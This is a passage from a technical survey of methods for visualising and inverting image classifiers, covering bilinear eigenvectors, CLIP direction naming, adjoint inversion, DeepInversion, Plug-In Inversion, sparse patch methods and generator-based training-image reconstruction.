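Pearce and colleagues also tested the method on a task with a known answer, taken from a public interpretability challenge. The challenge had asked researchers to work out the rule behind a classifier that answered "true" for images resembling either a particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task. Its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was a picture of the 1. The result is convincing, but the task suits the method unusually well,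 because (v·x)² treats a pattern and its negative alike. The task also required a network with bias terms, which the digit classifiers did not have.

### Overfitting and input noise

Networks trained without regularisation had eigenvectors with large values at scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. The networks had probably fitted a few unusual training images. Test accuracy alone would hardly reveal this, since digits rarely reach those pixels in the test images either.

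To check that the edge pixels mattered, Pearce and colleagues used an eigenvector to build a pattern by hand, using only pixels that were active in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding this pattern to other digits made the network misclassify them much more often than adding the same pattern with its pixels shuffled. The eigenvector had therefore revealed a real weakness in the network, which could be exploited without a gradient search.

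They also made such patterns for a network with cleaner eigenvectors. Each pattern had to activate one eigenvector in a set of ten without activating the other nine. The pattern for one eigenvector that looked like a 3 did not look like a 3 at all, although it pushed the network towards that answer. Even in a network this simple, the smallest change that activates a feature alone can look quite different from the picture the feature resembles.

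Adding Gaussian noise to the training images removed most of the stray edge pixels and made the eigenvectors look more like digits. In the earlier paper, adding noise to the input of every layer also raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images made the eigenvectors smoother but did not stop the overfitting, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, had little effect. The effect of noise on the number of important eigenvectors is less clear. Pearce and colleagues write in their main text that more noise leaves fewer large eigenvalues, but the measurements in their appendix show that it leaves more, and there they attribute the reduction to weight decay.

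The method itself uses only the weights, with no image prior, but as with adversarial training, the cleaner pictures come from a different network.

### The cost of an unusual architecture

The main limitation is that the network must have bilinear layers, which hardly any existing image classifier has. Pearce and colleagues converted a language model with a related kind of layer by gradually removing the nonlinearity while they continued training, which slightly reduced performance. They did not try this with an image classifier. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) suggests that the layers need not be exactly bilinear. It reports similar eigenvectors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST for a layer with a modified quadratic function, but this network must also be specially built.

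Depth is another obstacle because the number of pictures multiplies with each layer. In a network with two bilinear layers, each eigenvector of the second layer can serve as the output direction for a new decomposition of the first. If each layer has 300 eigenvectors, this gives 90,000 pictures for one class, and a third layer would give 27 million. Pearce and colleagues applied this method to a two-layer digit classifier and found that, in the most important pictures for 6, sharp strokes specific to the digit raised the score, while vague shapes resembling a 6 lowered it. They suggest that this helps the network reject other digits that look roughly like a 6.

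For deeper networks, Pearce and colleagues instead take the output directions from sparse autoencoders, which are trained to express activations as combinations of a few features. Training them requires data. Since all the eigenvectors for one class must be at right angles to each other, the decomposition may also split a feature across several pictures if it overlaps with another feature. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives readable pictures for a classifier of large colour photographs.

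### Naming directions in CLIP's weights

A standard vision transformer also contains linear parts. Its attention heads pass information between image patches. How much a head passes from one patch to another depends on the image, but a fixed matrix W determines what it passes. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) analyses CLIP's image network starting from this matrix.

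W is not symmetric, so the analysis uses the singular value decomposition instead of eigenvectors. For an input x, written as a row of numbers, it gives

xW = Σ σᵢ(x·uᵢ)vᵢ

The head measures how much of the direction uᵢ is in x, multiplies this by the strength σᵢ, and adds that amount of the direction vᵢ to its output. The main model in the study has 16 heads per layer and 64 such pairs per head, so the last four layers contain 4,096 pairs.

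These directions are lists of 1,024 internal numbers, which nobody can view as an image. But CLIP places images and texts in a shared space, so Gentile and colleagues describe each direction in words:

1. Apply CLIP's final normalisation and projection to carry the direction into the shared space.
2. Subtract the average image vector from it, and the average text vector from the vectors of all candidate terms. This reduces the gap between CLIP's image and text vectors.
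3. From about 1.35 million terms in ConceptNet, a public database of general knowledge, choose the one closest to the direction.
4. Add further terms one at a time. Each should match the part of the direction that the chosen terms do not yet explain and also be similar in meaning to those terms. After each addition, refit the weights of all the terms, allowing no negative weights.

The five terms describing the strongest output direction of one head in the last layer were "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors", "scarlet reds" and "red background". Other directions in that head corresponded to other colours, while another head corresponded to materials and a third to letters. Some descriptions were less tidy, such as that of a direction in the colour head labelled yellow-blue, which included "nashville warbler" and "facebook sl s".

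Gentile and colleagues call the method fully data-free, but the average image vector in step 2 comes from CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned images. This dependence on data is minor, since it involves a single vector and CC12M was not the training set of the model they studied. The method also needs CLIP's text network, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

### Testing the names

A description could be coherent but wrong, so Gentile and colleagues rebuilt each direction from its terms and compared it with the original. They also had a language model rate how well the terms fitted together. Taking the nearest terms gave coherent lists that rebuilt the direction poorly. Reconstructions improved when they left out the preference for similar terms, but the lists became disjointed. Their method balanced coherence and accuracy, though even 50 terms did not rebuild every direction accurately.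 Replacing the directions in the last layer with their reconstructions hardly affected classification accuracy on several datasets.

The best evidence comes from removing directions and testing the classifier on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background often does not match the bird's habitat. A classifier that relies on the background makes mistakes on these pictures. Gentile and colleagues used a language model to pick out the directions whose terms referred to backgrounds or places, then set the strengths of those directions to zero. Accuracy rose from 73.5% to 82.7% overall, and from 47.9% to 70.6% in the group of images with the worst results. Removing the same number of directions at random lowered both figures slightly, so the names identified directions that affected the classifier in the expected way. TextSpan, an earlier method that names whole heads by running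 the network on many images, did nearly as well, with 81.8% and 68.0%.

Other edits had much smaller effects. Amplifying the directions relevant to a task raised accuracy by one percentage point or less on flowers, aircraft and textures. In another test, the goal was to retrieve safe pictures and captions even for unsafe queries. Suppressing directions related to violence, nudity and similar content raised the success rate only from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. The relevant information may lie partly in components the analysis leaves out, such as the feed-forward layers between the attention layers, or some relevant directions may not be identifiable from their names.

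The decomposition is also not unique when two singular values are equal, because applying the same rotation to their two input directions and their two output directions gives an equally valid decomposition. When the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the directions substantially, which could change the names given to them. The same is true of eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues. Directions whose values are large and well separated from the others are therefore safer to interpret than those in the long tail.

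*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) has the related aim of reading whole circuits of concepts from vision transformers. However, words are a limited substitute for pictures of what a network responds to. The label "winterwear", for example, does not show which shapes or textures the direction depends on.

### One picture per channel, for a given photograph

Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, gets pictures from ordinary convolutional classifiers by starting from a photograph. Each stage of the network has a Jacobian at that photograph, and the transpose of this table, also called the adjoint, carries a pattern of activations back towards the pixels. The procedure for one channel is as follows:

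1. Run the classifier on the photograph and record the activations of the last convolutional stage.
2. Keep the activations of one channel and set all the others to zero.
3. Carry the result back through the network, one stage at a time, by multiplying it by the transposed Jacobians.
4. After each stage, and again at the pixels, shift and scale each channel of the signal to a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and offset.

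Step 4 makes each channel give a recognisable picture. Without it, the result is the gradient of half the sum of the channel's squared activations, which looks like noise. A weighted sum of the pictures, in which more active channels count more, should reproduce the photograph. Shu trains the scales and offsets on each dataset's training images to make this reconstruction as accurate as possible, and leaves the classifier's own weights unchanged. The method needs an input photograph and training data, so it is not data-free. Its basis also differs for every photograph, whereas the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer are the same for all photographs.

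The table compares reconstructions of ImageNet photographs from a ResNet-50. SSIM measures similarity in local brightness, contrast and structure, and LPIPS measures the distance between two images' features in another network. Both scores are multiplied by 100.

| Method | SSIM (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint without corrections | 4.8 | 109.5 |
| Pixel search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 7.5 | 99.0 |
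| Pixel search on a robust network (Engstrom and colleagues) | 7.6 | 105.2 |
| Trained decoder (UpConvNet) | 15.9 | 89.3 |
| Adjoint inversion (Shu) | 41.7 | 43.0 |

Adjoint inversion also had the best scores with the three other networks on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, the ranking depended on the size at which Shu compared the images. With images enlarged to 224 pixels, the trained decoder scored 0.60 on SSIM and adjoint inversion scored 0.33. When Shu shrank the same outputs back to 32 pixels, the decoder scored 0.28 and adjoint inversion scored 0.44.

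The comparison slightly favours adjoint inversion, because it uses more information. A decoder receives only the activations of the last stage, whereas the Jacobians in adjoint inversion depend on every layer, including which units in the earliest layers were active for this photograph. Those layers can supply details such as the position of an edge, even if the last stage did not keep them. The high scores show that the whole procedure preserves the scene, but they are weak evidence that the deepest channels do.

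### Cancellation between positive and negative weights

The same pictures can show how the classifier combines its channels. For a chosen class, its last layer gives channel i a positive or negative weight wᵢ. If Vᵢ is the picture for channel i, the class picture is Σ wᵢVᵢ. Shu splits this sum into the channels with positive weights and those with negative weights, and compares the picture from each part with the full class picture.

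The positive and negative parts both showed the whole scene, rather than separating the object from the background. Only their sum concentrated on the object. Shu measured this with CUB, a set of bird photographs with an outline of each bird, and ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network. The area inside the outline contained 42.5% of the energy (the sum of squared pixel values) in each part, but 72.2% in the full class picture. The same effect appeared in four convolutional networks and in photographs of cats and dogs.

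This can happen in an image of two pixels, where the first is the object and the second is the background. If the positive part is (5, 6) and the negative part is (−4, −6), the object accounts for 41% of the energy in the positive part and 31% in the negative part. The background cancels when the parts are added, so their sum, (1, 0), contains only the object. Shu calls this destructive interference, by analogy with waves.

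It is less certain that each channel of the classifier holds the whole scene, as "holographic" in the title suggests. For each bird photograph, a single shared pattern accounted for 77% of the energy in the channel pictures on average, compared with at most 15% in scrambled or random versions. But all the channel pictures pass through the same Jacobians and corrections, which could produce much of what the pictures share. When Shu left the corrections untrained, the pictures were spread almost as widely across the image, although they bore little resemblance to the photograph. Adding a mild penalty for spread-out pictures during training made them more concentrated and, for the birds, improved the reconstruction. So how much of the scene each channel picture covers depends partly on how Shu trains the corrections.

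The differences between the channel pictures do reflect something about the classifier. Shu marked the tail in one photograph of a Birman cat and ranked the channels by how much of their pictures' energy fell on it. Switching off the top 70% of channels lowered the average probability of "Birman" across all test photographs of the breed to 0.61, compared with 0.88 for the bottom 70% and 0.83 for a random 70%. The ranking came from one photograph but worked for others, so it must reflect something stable about the channels.

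Shu also adapted the method to a vision transformer. Training the corrections raised the correlation between the reconstruction and the photograph from 0.009 to 0.217, which is still low. The transformer's full class picture was not more concentrated on the animal than both of its parts were. The cancellation may therefore be specific to convolutional networks, or the transformer pictures may be too poor to show it.

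## Matching stored statistics, and inverting vision transformers

Most convolutional networks since about 2015 have used batch normalisation layers, which store statistics that summarise the training images. Optimising a noise image to match these statistics can produce far more realistic class images than smoothness penalties alone. Vision transformers store no such statistics, so inverting them requires a different method.

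### What a batch-norm layer stores

A network processes its training images in batches. For each channel, a batch-norm layer computes the mean and variance of the activations over all images and positions in the batch, subtracts the mean, and divides by the square root of the variance. A trained scale and offset follow. After training, the network may have to classify a single image, so the layer also keeps running values for later use. After each batch it typically updates them as follows:

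running mean ← 0.9 × running mean + 0.1 × batch mean

The running variance follows the same rule, and these running values are the batch-norm statistics. Each batch's influence shrinks by a tenth with every update and falls to about 0.5% of its initial size after 50 updates, so the statistics mostly describe the last few dozen batches.

ResNet-50, a common ImageNet classifier, stores 53,120 of these numbers, about a third of the number of values in one photograph. They do not record classes, positions or which features occur together. Suppose one channel responds to stripes and another to spots. If half the training images give activations of (2, 0) and the other half give (0, 2), both channels have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. A synthetic batch in which half the images have both patterns, (2, 2), and half have neither, (0, 0), has the same means and variances. The difference could show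 up only in the statistics of a later layer that responds to the combination.

### The DeepInversion objective

In 2017 Lopes and others had synthesised inputs from layer statistics saved for that purpose. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Dreaming to Distill*, pointed out that batch-norm layers already contain suitable statistics. Their method, DeepInversion, starts from a batch x of noise images with target classes y and minimises

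L(x, y) + α₁R_tv(x) + α₂‖x‖ + α₃ Σ_l ( ‖μ_l(x) − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l(x) − v_l‖ )

- L is the class loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the target class.
- R_tv and ‖x‖ are the familiar penalties on total variation and on the length of the image vector.
- The sum runs over the layers l. It compares the synthetic batch's channel means μ_l and variances σ²_l with the stored means m_l and variances v_l.

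The last term applies to the whole batch, so one image can have unusual activations if the other images offset them. The term would fully describe each channel only if the activations were Gaussian, as Yin and colleagues assume.

For ImageNet, they optimised 1,216 images at a time for 20,000 steps, which took two hours on eight GPUs. The images from a ResNet-50 showed clouds around a balloon, water around a catamaran and forest below a volcano. The stored statistics may explain why clouds and water appear somewhere in the batch, but they cannot link water to catamarans because they do not record classes. That link more likely comes from the weights, through the class loss.

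Other ImageNet classifiers mostly recognised the intended class, with accuracies from 80.1% for VGG-11 to 94.4% for ResNet-18. On images made with the two pixel penalties but without the statistics, VGG-11 scored 6.7% and ResNet-18 scored 28.0%. The images made with the statistics therefore contain class features that several networks share, although all these networks learned from the same photographs.

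DeepInversion needs no images once its settings are fixed. On CIFAR-10, however, Yin and colleagues chose the weights α that gave the highest accuracy in a second network trained on the synthetic images. Measuring that accuracy presumably required real test images.

### Training a student that disagrees

The method is meant to train that second network by knowledge distillation, in which a new student network learns to reproduce the class probabilities that a trained teacher network gives for a set of images. Here, the images are synthetic.

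A student network soon stops learning from images that all resemble each other. Adaptive DeepInversion therefore adds a penalty, 1 − JS, that is high when the teacher and student make similar predictions. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of KL(p_T, M) and KL(p_S, M), where p_T and p_S are the two networks' probabilities, M is their average, and KL measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, identical predictions give JS = 0 and a penalty of 1. If the teacher assigns all its probability to "cat" and the student to "dog", JS is 1 and the penalty is 0. The search thus favours images that the teacher classifies easily and the student does not.

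The table gives the accuracy of students on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Each row adds one term to the search.

| Images from | VGG-11 to VGG-11 | ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Class loss only | 13.6% | 13.6% |
| With pixel penalties | 36.6% | 30.0% |
| With batch-norm statistics | 84.2% | 91.4% |
| With student disagreement | 90.8% | 93.3% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.3% | 95.4% |

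Matching the stored statistics made by far the largest difference. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights on 140,000 DeepInversion images reached 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for its teacher.

The disagreement term is less useful for visualising what the teacher has learned. It favours images on which a particular student still disagrees with the teacher, so a different student would lead to different images from the same teacher.

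### Why vision transformers lack a target

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the patches through the attention layers, and its final state determines the class scores. These networks use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation, rescaling each token by the mean and variance of its own numbers. For example, the token (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). The network computes these means and variances anew for every image and does not store them, so the last term of the DeepInversion objective has no m_l or v_l to match.

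One remedy is to collect the missing statistics from real images. *InvCoSS* (2025), which deals with medical images, runs the trained network once over its training set and saves the means and variances of each transformer block. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Inversion with Layer-Specific Modeling and Alignment for Data-Free Continual Learning*, do something similar for CLIP. They consider this fully compatible with a data-free setting because the saved numbers are highly compressed and do not identify anyone. But computing the statistics requires the images, so this does not help a researcher who has only the downloaded network.

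It makes sense to want more than a class label, because many different feature vectors give the same low class loss, and the features of images made from labels have been found to drift away from those of real images.

Not all the statistics seem to be necessary. In *Beyond Statistical Priors*, He, Chu and colleagues (2026) matched the statistics of one block at a time. For transformer teachers, they computed activation statistics for the purpose. With both convolutional and transformer teachers, matching only the deepest block trained students almost as well as matching all blocks, while matching a shallow block hardly helped. In the deep blocks of a ResNet, the statistics of individual images also formed a separate cluster for each class. He, Chu and colleagues conclude that the statistics work because they carry information about the content of images rather than their texture. But the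 experiment measured student accuracy and closeness to real images, so shallow statistics might still affect how natural an image looks to a person.

Their own method, UniDFKD, does not use stored statistics. It trains a generator on a language model's descriptions of each class, and encourages the evidence for the class to lie near the centre of the image. Compared with the best earlier method, student accuracy rose by an average of 17 percentage points when teacher and student were of the same type, and 24 points when they were of different types. However, the change makes the images less useful for explaining the classifier, because a bird's position in the middle of an image may come from the centring rule and its plumage from the language model's description.

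### Plug-In Inversion

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *Plug-In Inversion*, take the opposite approach and use no outside information about the classes. They drop the penalties as well as the statistics, and rely on random alterations and an image that grows during the search. The search has seven stages of 400 steps each, and every new stage begins as follows:

1. Enlarge the current image to a size halfway between its own and that of the new stage.
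2. Fill the border with random noise to reach the full new size.
3. Lower the class loss, averaged over several copies of the image with randomly changed colours.

For example, to go from 64 to 96 pixels across, the method enlarges the image to 80 pixels and adds 8 pixels of noise on each side.

With this enlargement, called zoom, the overall structure forms at low resolution and the details come later. Without it, parts of a jay were split across the edges in one image. DeepInversion can also start at low resolution, mainly to save time, but Plug-In Inversion enlarges the image throughout.

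Centering adds a border so that the search places important content in the middle first and builds outwards. In a picture of a border terrier, the dog's eye formed near the centre. Without centering, most of the recognisable content scattered towards the edges, because a convolutional network gives an object similar scores wherever it appears.

The colour changes, called ColorShift, alter the brightness and contrast of each colour channel. Much like random shifts of position, they make noise patterns that depend on exact pixel values lose their effect. Ghiasi and colleagues tested this by adding a total-variation penalty and varying its weight from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴. As the weight increased, pictures of a cash machine went from noisy to blurred without ColorShift but hardly changed with it. The copies in step 3 form an ensemble, which keeps the search from following the gradient of any one colouring.

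The same settings worked on dozens of networks, including vision transformers and networks made only of fully connected layers. As far as Ghiasi and colleagues knew, nobody had successfully inverted either kind before. Fixed settings also make pictures from different networks easier to compare, because nobody has tuned the method to each network, though the alterations may still suit some architectures better than others.

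Plug-In Inversion is among the strictest data-free methods, but it imposes a composition on its images. Zoom and centering are partly why an object appears in the middle at a sensible size, and exact colours mean little because the search averages over random recolourings. The demonstrations of what each alteration adds use an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which is easier to invert than an ordinary classifier, and they do not show how much each alteration matters for a transformer.

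### Stopping work on the background

Transformers are also slow to invert, because every step processes all the patches in every layer. *Sparse Model Inversion* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) saves time by discarding most of the patches during the search. It ranks them by the class token's attention to them in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. In a search of 4,000 steps, it discards the lowest-ranked 30% of the remaining patches after steps 50, 100, 200 and 300. This leaves 0.7⁴, or about 24%, of the image, and the rest stays black.

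They argue that optimising the background achieves little. In one test, optimising the patches identified as background lowered the class loss only from 10.78 to 10.69, whereas optimising the foreground lowered it to 0.12. They also argue that the search may reproduce spurious correlations, such as a garden behind a sunflower or mountains and a lake behind a bird. They call this "hallucination" and warn that a student model could learn these correlations from the images.

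On DeiT-Base, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the search ran 3.79 times as fast. Hu and colleagues then used 32 of the images for quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits and needs sample images to find the usual range of activations. With 4-bit weights, the quantised network reached 77.5% accuracy on ImageNet using sparse images and 76.0% using complete ones. For the smaller DeiT-Tiny, sparse images gave slightly lower accuracy than complete ones (64.0% against 64.3%).

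Other students were trained on images from teachers trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, sparse images raised the accuracy of a DeiT-Tiny student from 69.5% to 90.1%, almost equal to its teacher's. On CIFAR-100, the two kinds of image worked about equally well. These students had been pretrained on ImageNet, and only their last layer was retrained. The tests used ordinary CIFAR images, so they could not show whether the students relied less on backgrounds.

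This method blacks out the "hallucinated" background, which may be the most useful part of the image for an auditor looking for spurious cues.

### The discarded patches

*Patch Rebirth* questions whether the discarded patches were unimportant. Its first experiment kept 24% of the patches of each CIFAR-10 image, chosen in four ways, and continued the search to the end. A student trained on the patches with the most attention reached 92.5% accuracy. Patches with the least attention, random patches, and patches from the top of the image all gave about 92.7%.

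The pictures changed in the same way. After 2,000 steps, the high-attention patches already showed a bee, while the patches at the top of the image showed nothing recognisable. After 4,000 steps, the top patches showed a bee too.

The class loss may explain why both groups' observations can be right. Its gradient with respect to the target logit has size 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the target class. This size falls from almost 1 at a loss of 10.78, where p is close to zero, to 0.11 at a loss of 0.12, where p is 0.89. Once a few patches contain enough of a bee, the other patches therefore receive little gradient. Removing the bee patches raises the loss, and the gradient grows again.

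The *Patch Rebirth* method uses this. After 1,000 steps, its four-part version removes the quarter of the patches with the most attention and saves them as one sparse image. It continues with the rest, saving another quarter after 2,000 steps, another after 3,000, and the remaining patches at the end, so one search yields four images. The table compares it with the other methods for a DeiT-Base teacher that scores 80.6% on CIFAR-100. Speeds are for a set of 128 images.

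| | All patches | Sparse Model Inversion | *Patch Rebirth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches missing from each image | 0% | 76% | 75% |
| Steps per second | 1.10 | 3.92 | 6.40 |
| DeiT-Base student | 79.8% | 77.6% | 79.6% |
| DeiT-Small student | 67.6% | 45.1% | 62.9% |
| DeiT-Tiny student | 54.9% | 24.3% | 43.3% |

*Patch Rebirth* was more than ten times as fast as inverting all patches when it used seven parts instead of four, but the accuracy of the DeiT-Tiny student fell to 21.3%. For ImageNet quantisation of DeiT-Base with 4-bit weights, the three methods differed by less than one percentage point.

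The two studies also disagree about complete images. With a DeiT-Base teacher and student on CIFAR-10, complete images gave 90.0% accuracy for Hu and colleagues and 95.0% in *Patch Rebirth*. Hu and colleagues trained only the student's last layer, whereas *Patch Rebirth* describes fine-tuning the student, which may explain the gap. Whether backgrounds help or harm seems to depend on both the training procedure and the images.

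The disagreement matters most when interpreting the black patches in the pictures. Hu and colleagues remove patches only in the first 300 of 4,000 steps, when the image is still mostly noise. The surviving patches are those where structure happened to form early, and the experiment with random patches indicates that a bee could have formed almost anywhere. A black area therefore does not mark what the network treats as background, and the shape of the surviving area is weak evidence of the object's shape.

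Both studies measured accuracy with DeiT models but made their published pictures with a transformer from CLIP, whose images look more natural to people. *Patch Rebirth* also used batch normalisation from convolutional networks for its pictures, so the visible bee may come partly from statistics that the transformer never stored.

### Images for training and images for explanation

Most of these methods are meant to train another network well, but their results are often presented as evidence that the images show what the first network learned. In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each image, so an image is useful if those probabilities are informative, whatever it looks like. An ambiguous smear that the teacher classifies as 60% aeroplane, 30% bird and 10% ship gives the student information about all three classes.

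*Patch Rebirth* took this to an extreme by training a CIFAR-10 student only on images made for the class "airplane". The student reached 93.8% accuracy across all ten classes. It had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it already had useful features and mainly needed to learn the teacher's class boundaries, but the aeroplane images still taught it to recognise other classes, such as cats and frogs. The images saved last, which were the most specific to aeroplanes, gave the lowest accuracy, 90.4%.

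Real photographs from other datasets can also train a student. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, an ImageNet student reached 72.3% accuracy when trained on 127,000 photographs from MS-COCO, compared with 68.0% when trained on DeepInversion images for the same number of passes through the data. Images from BigGAN gave only 64.0%, although they are more realistic than DeepInversion's. *IDeaL* (2026) instead uses "dead leaves" images, which are made of random overlapping shapes. Optimising these images without any information about the teachers or their datasets significantly improved the students. Such images cannot show what a particular teacher has learned, because they would be the same for any teacher.

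How natural synthetic images look does not reliably indicate how well they train a student. *NaturalInversion* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022) reported that DeepInversion images of CIFAR-10 had an FID of 197, against 29 for a generator trained on the real data. Their recall, which measures how much of the variety of real images they cover, was 0.003 out of 1. The same method had still trained a student to 91.4% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a simple generator tested in the same paper had a better FID than DeepInversion, 87 against 152, but its images trained a student to only 20% accuracy, against 42% for DeepInversion.

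DAFL, a 2019 method that trains a generator against the classifier, makes images that Yin and colleagues call "unrecognizable". Kim and colleagues nevertheless list it as the best method for distilling a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with 74.5% accuracy against 45.9% for DeepInversion. The first figure comes from the DAFL paper and the second from a new run. DAFL did very badly with some other pairs of networks.

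The ranking reversed when Kim and colleagues removed the teacher. They trained ResNet-18 networks from random weights on the synthetic images and tested them on real CIFAR-100 photographs. Accuracy was 32.4% with DAFL's images, 49.6% with DeepInversion's, and 74.6% with those from NaturalInversion, which fits a new generator to each batch and also matches the stored statistics. Without the teacher's probabilities, a network can recognise real photographs only if the synthetic images themselves contain features that go with each class.

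Success at this second kind of training is therefore much better evidence about the content of the images than success at distillation. But it does not make the images good explanations, because the useful features may be fine patterns that a person would miss, and some may come from the batch-norm statistics rather than from anything the classifier uses to decide.

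## Generators driven by the classifier, and recovery of training images

Most of the methods so far optimise one image or one batch at a time and start afresh for the next. A researcher can instead optimise a generator, a second network that turns random numbers into images. Let G(z, y) be the image that the generator makes from a random code z for class y. Training adjusts the generator's weights to lower the average, over many codes and classes, of

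L(f(G(z, y)), y)

where f is the classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and L is the class loss. The gradient passes back through the classifier to the pixels, as in a pixel search, and then on through the generator to its weights. After training, each new code gives a new image in a single pass.

This loss does not encourage variety among the images. The generator can reach a low loss by producing one successful image per class regardless of z, a failure known as mode collapse. Methods of this type therefore need extra terms that reward variety.

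If a generator is trained only on the classifier's responses, everything in its images comes from the classifier, the extra loss terms or the generator's own architecture. But a generator pretrained on photographs can produce realistic feathers without the classifier, which then only selects among the images the generator can make. A realistic feather is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything about feathers.

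### Network Inversion

In *Network Inversion and Its Applications*, Suhail, Tang and Sethi (2024) trained generators using only the responses of small convolutional classifiers. Each classifier had been trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

Giving the generator a plain class label produced too little variety, so the label was encoded in a random vector instead. For a task with three classes, softmax is applied to three random numbers, and the position of the largest gives the class. The vectors (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) both represent the first class but are different inputs. Partway through, the generator also receives a grid with ones in the row and column of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. Heavy dropout varies the images further.

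The training loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

- Cross-entropy, the same class loss, −log p, as in DeepInversion.
- The KL divergence between the input vector and the classifier's probabilities.
- The average cosine similarity between the classifier's features for different images in a batch.
- An orthogonality term, the average of (Gᵢⱼ − δᵢⱼ)², where Gᵢⱼ is the inner product of the features of images i and j, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

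The first two terms conflict slightly. If they have equal weight and the input is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), their sum is smallest when the probabilities are (0.75, 0.15, 0.10), halfway between the input and complete certainty.

The last two terms reward the generator for reaching the same class in different ways. For example, if a class has last-layer weights (1, 1), images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1) both score 1, although their features are at right angles. Real images of one class usually have similar features near the end of a classifier, so rewarding variety can also push generated images away from typical members of the class.

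The classifier assigned the intended label to more than 95% of the generated images, a figure Suhail and colleagues call inversion accuracy. It measures how well the generator did what they trained it to do, not how closely the images resemble real ones. They describe the images as "unlike anything the model was trained on". None of the four terms favours natural-looking images, and the classifier would assign any given label to far more arbitrary images than natural ones.

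The variety also depends partly on the settings. In a plot of the classifier's features, the generated images of each class formed two clusters, and giving the cosine term more weight produced more clusters, so the number of clusters does not show how many kinds of "seven" the classifier has learned. Suhail and colleagues also found that real and generated images of the same class activated different sets of features.

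They added the arbitrary images to an extra "garbage" class and retrained the classifier. When they tested a digit classifier on clothing, or a clothing classifier on digits, it assigned most of the images to the garbage class.

### Training-like images

In *Network Inversion for Training-Like Data Reconstruction*, Suhail and Sethi (2024) steered the generator towards images that resemble the training set. They expect a classifier to be more confident about its training images than about arbitrary ones, and its outputs to change less when those images change slightly. They also expect the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to be smaller, because training has already reduced the loss on those images. They added a term for each of these properties, along with penalties for rough images and impossible pixel values.

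The gradient term probably adds little to the confidence term. Once the classifier is nearly certain about an image, even an arbitrary one, the gradient of the class loss with respect to the logits is almost zero, and the gradient with respect to the weights is usually tiny too. Requiring stable predictions seems more useful because, like random shifts, it works against noise that depends on exact pixel values.

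The resulting images captured the general structure of each class, though some CIFAR-10 images were imperfect. Image quality fell as the training set grew from 1,000 to 60,000 images for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and from 1,000 to 10,000 for the other two datasets. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but the generated images alone do not show that any of them reproduces a particular training image.

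### Leakage by architecture

In *Privacy Preserving Properties of Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) applied the same method to three architectures: a fully connected network with five layers, a vision transformer with three attention layers, and a network with three convolutional layers. The table gives the average SSIM, a measure of structural similarity, between the reconstructions and their closest training images.

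| Architecture | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |

The fully connected network scored highest on every dataset. Suhail and Sethi suggest that it memorises more easily because each pixel has its own weights. A convolutional network reuses its filters across the image and discards detail when it pools neighbouring values, whereas their transformer has no pooling. They write that convolutional networks leak least on all four datasets, but on SVHN the transformer scored slightly lower.

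These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of leakage without a baseline. Any well-drawn seven will closely resemble one of the thousands of sevens in MNIST, even if the classifier has memorised none of them. Comparing the reconstructions with their closest test images would provide a baseline. If the reconstructions were no closer to the training images than to the test images, the scores would reflect how natural the reconstructions look rather than what the classifier has memorised.

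### Borrowing a pretrained generator

In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) kept both the generator and the classifier fixed and searched for a generator input that strongly activated a chosen unit in the classifier. Their generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, a variant of AlexNet. The resulting images looked much more realistic than earlier feature visualisations.

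To find out how much of the visualisations came from the generator, the researchers trained new classifiers on 1,000 ordinary ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered ones. In the altered classes, the photographs had shuffled quarters, swapped colour channels or blurred details. The visualisations of the altered classes showed these changes, although the generator had learned from ordinary photographs. The classifier therefore influences layout, colour and sharpness, but the experiment does not show where the finer details come from.

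The images were better when the classifier was CaffeNet itself than when it was GoogLeNet or ResNet-50. This may be because the generator suits CaffeNet better, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks. Either way, a blurrier image from ResNet-50 does not mean that it has learned the class less precisely.

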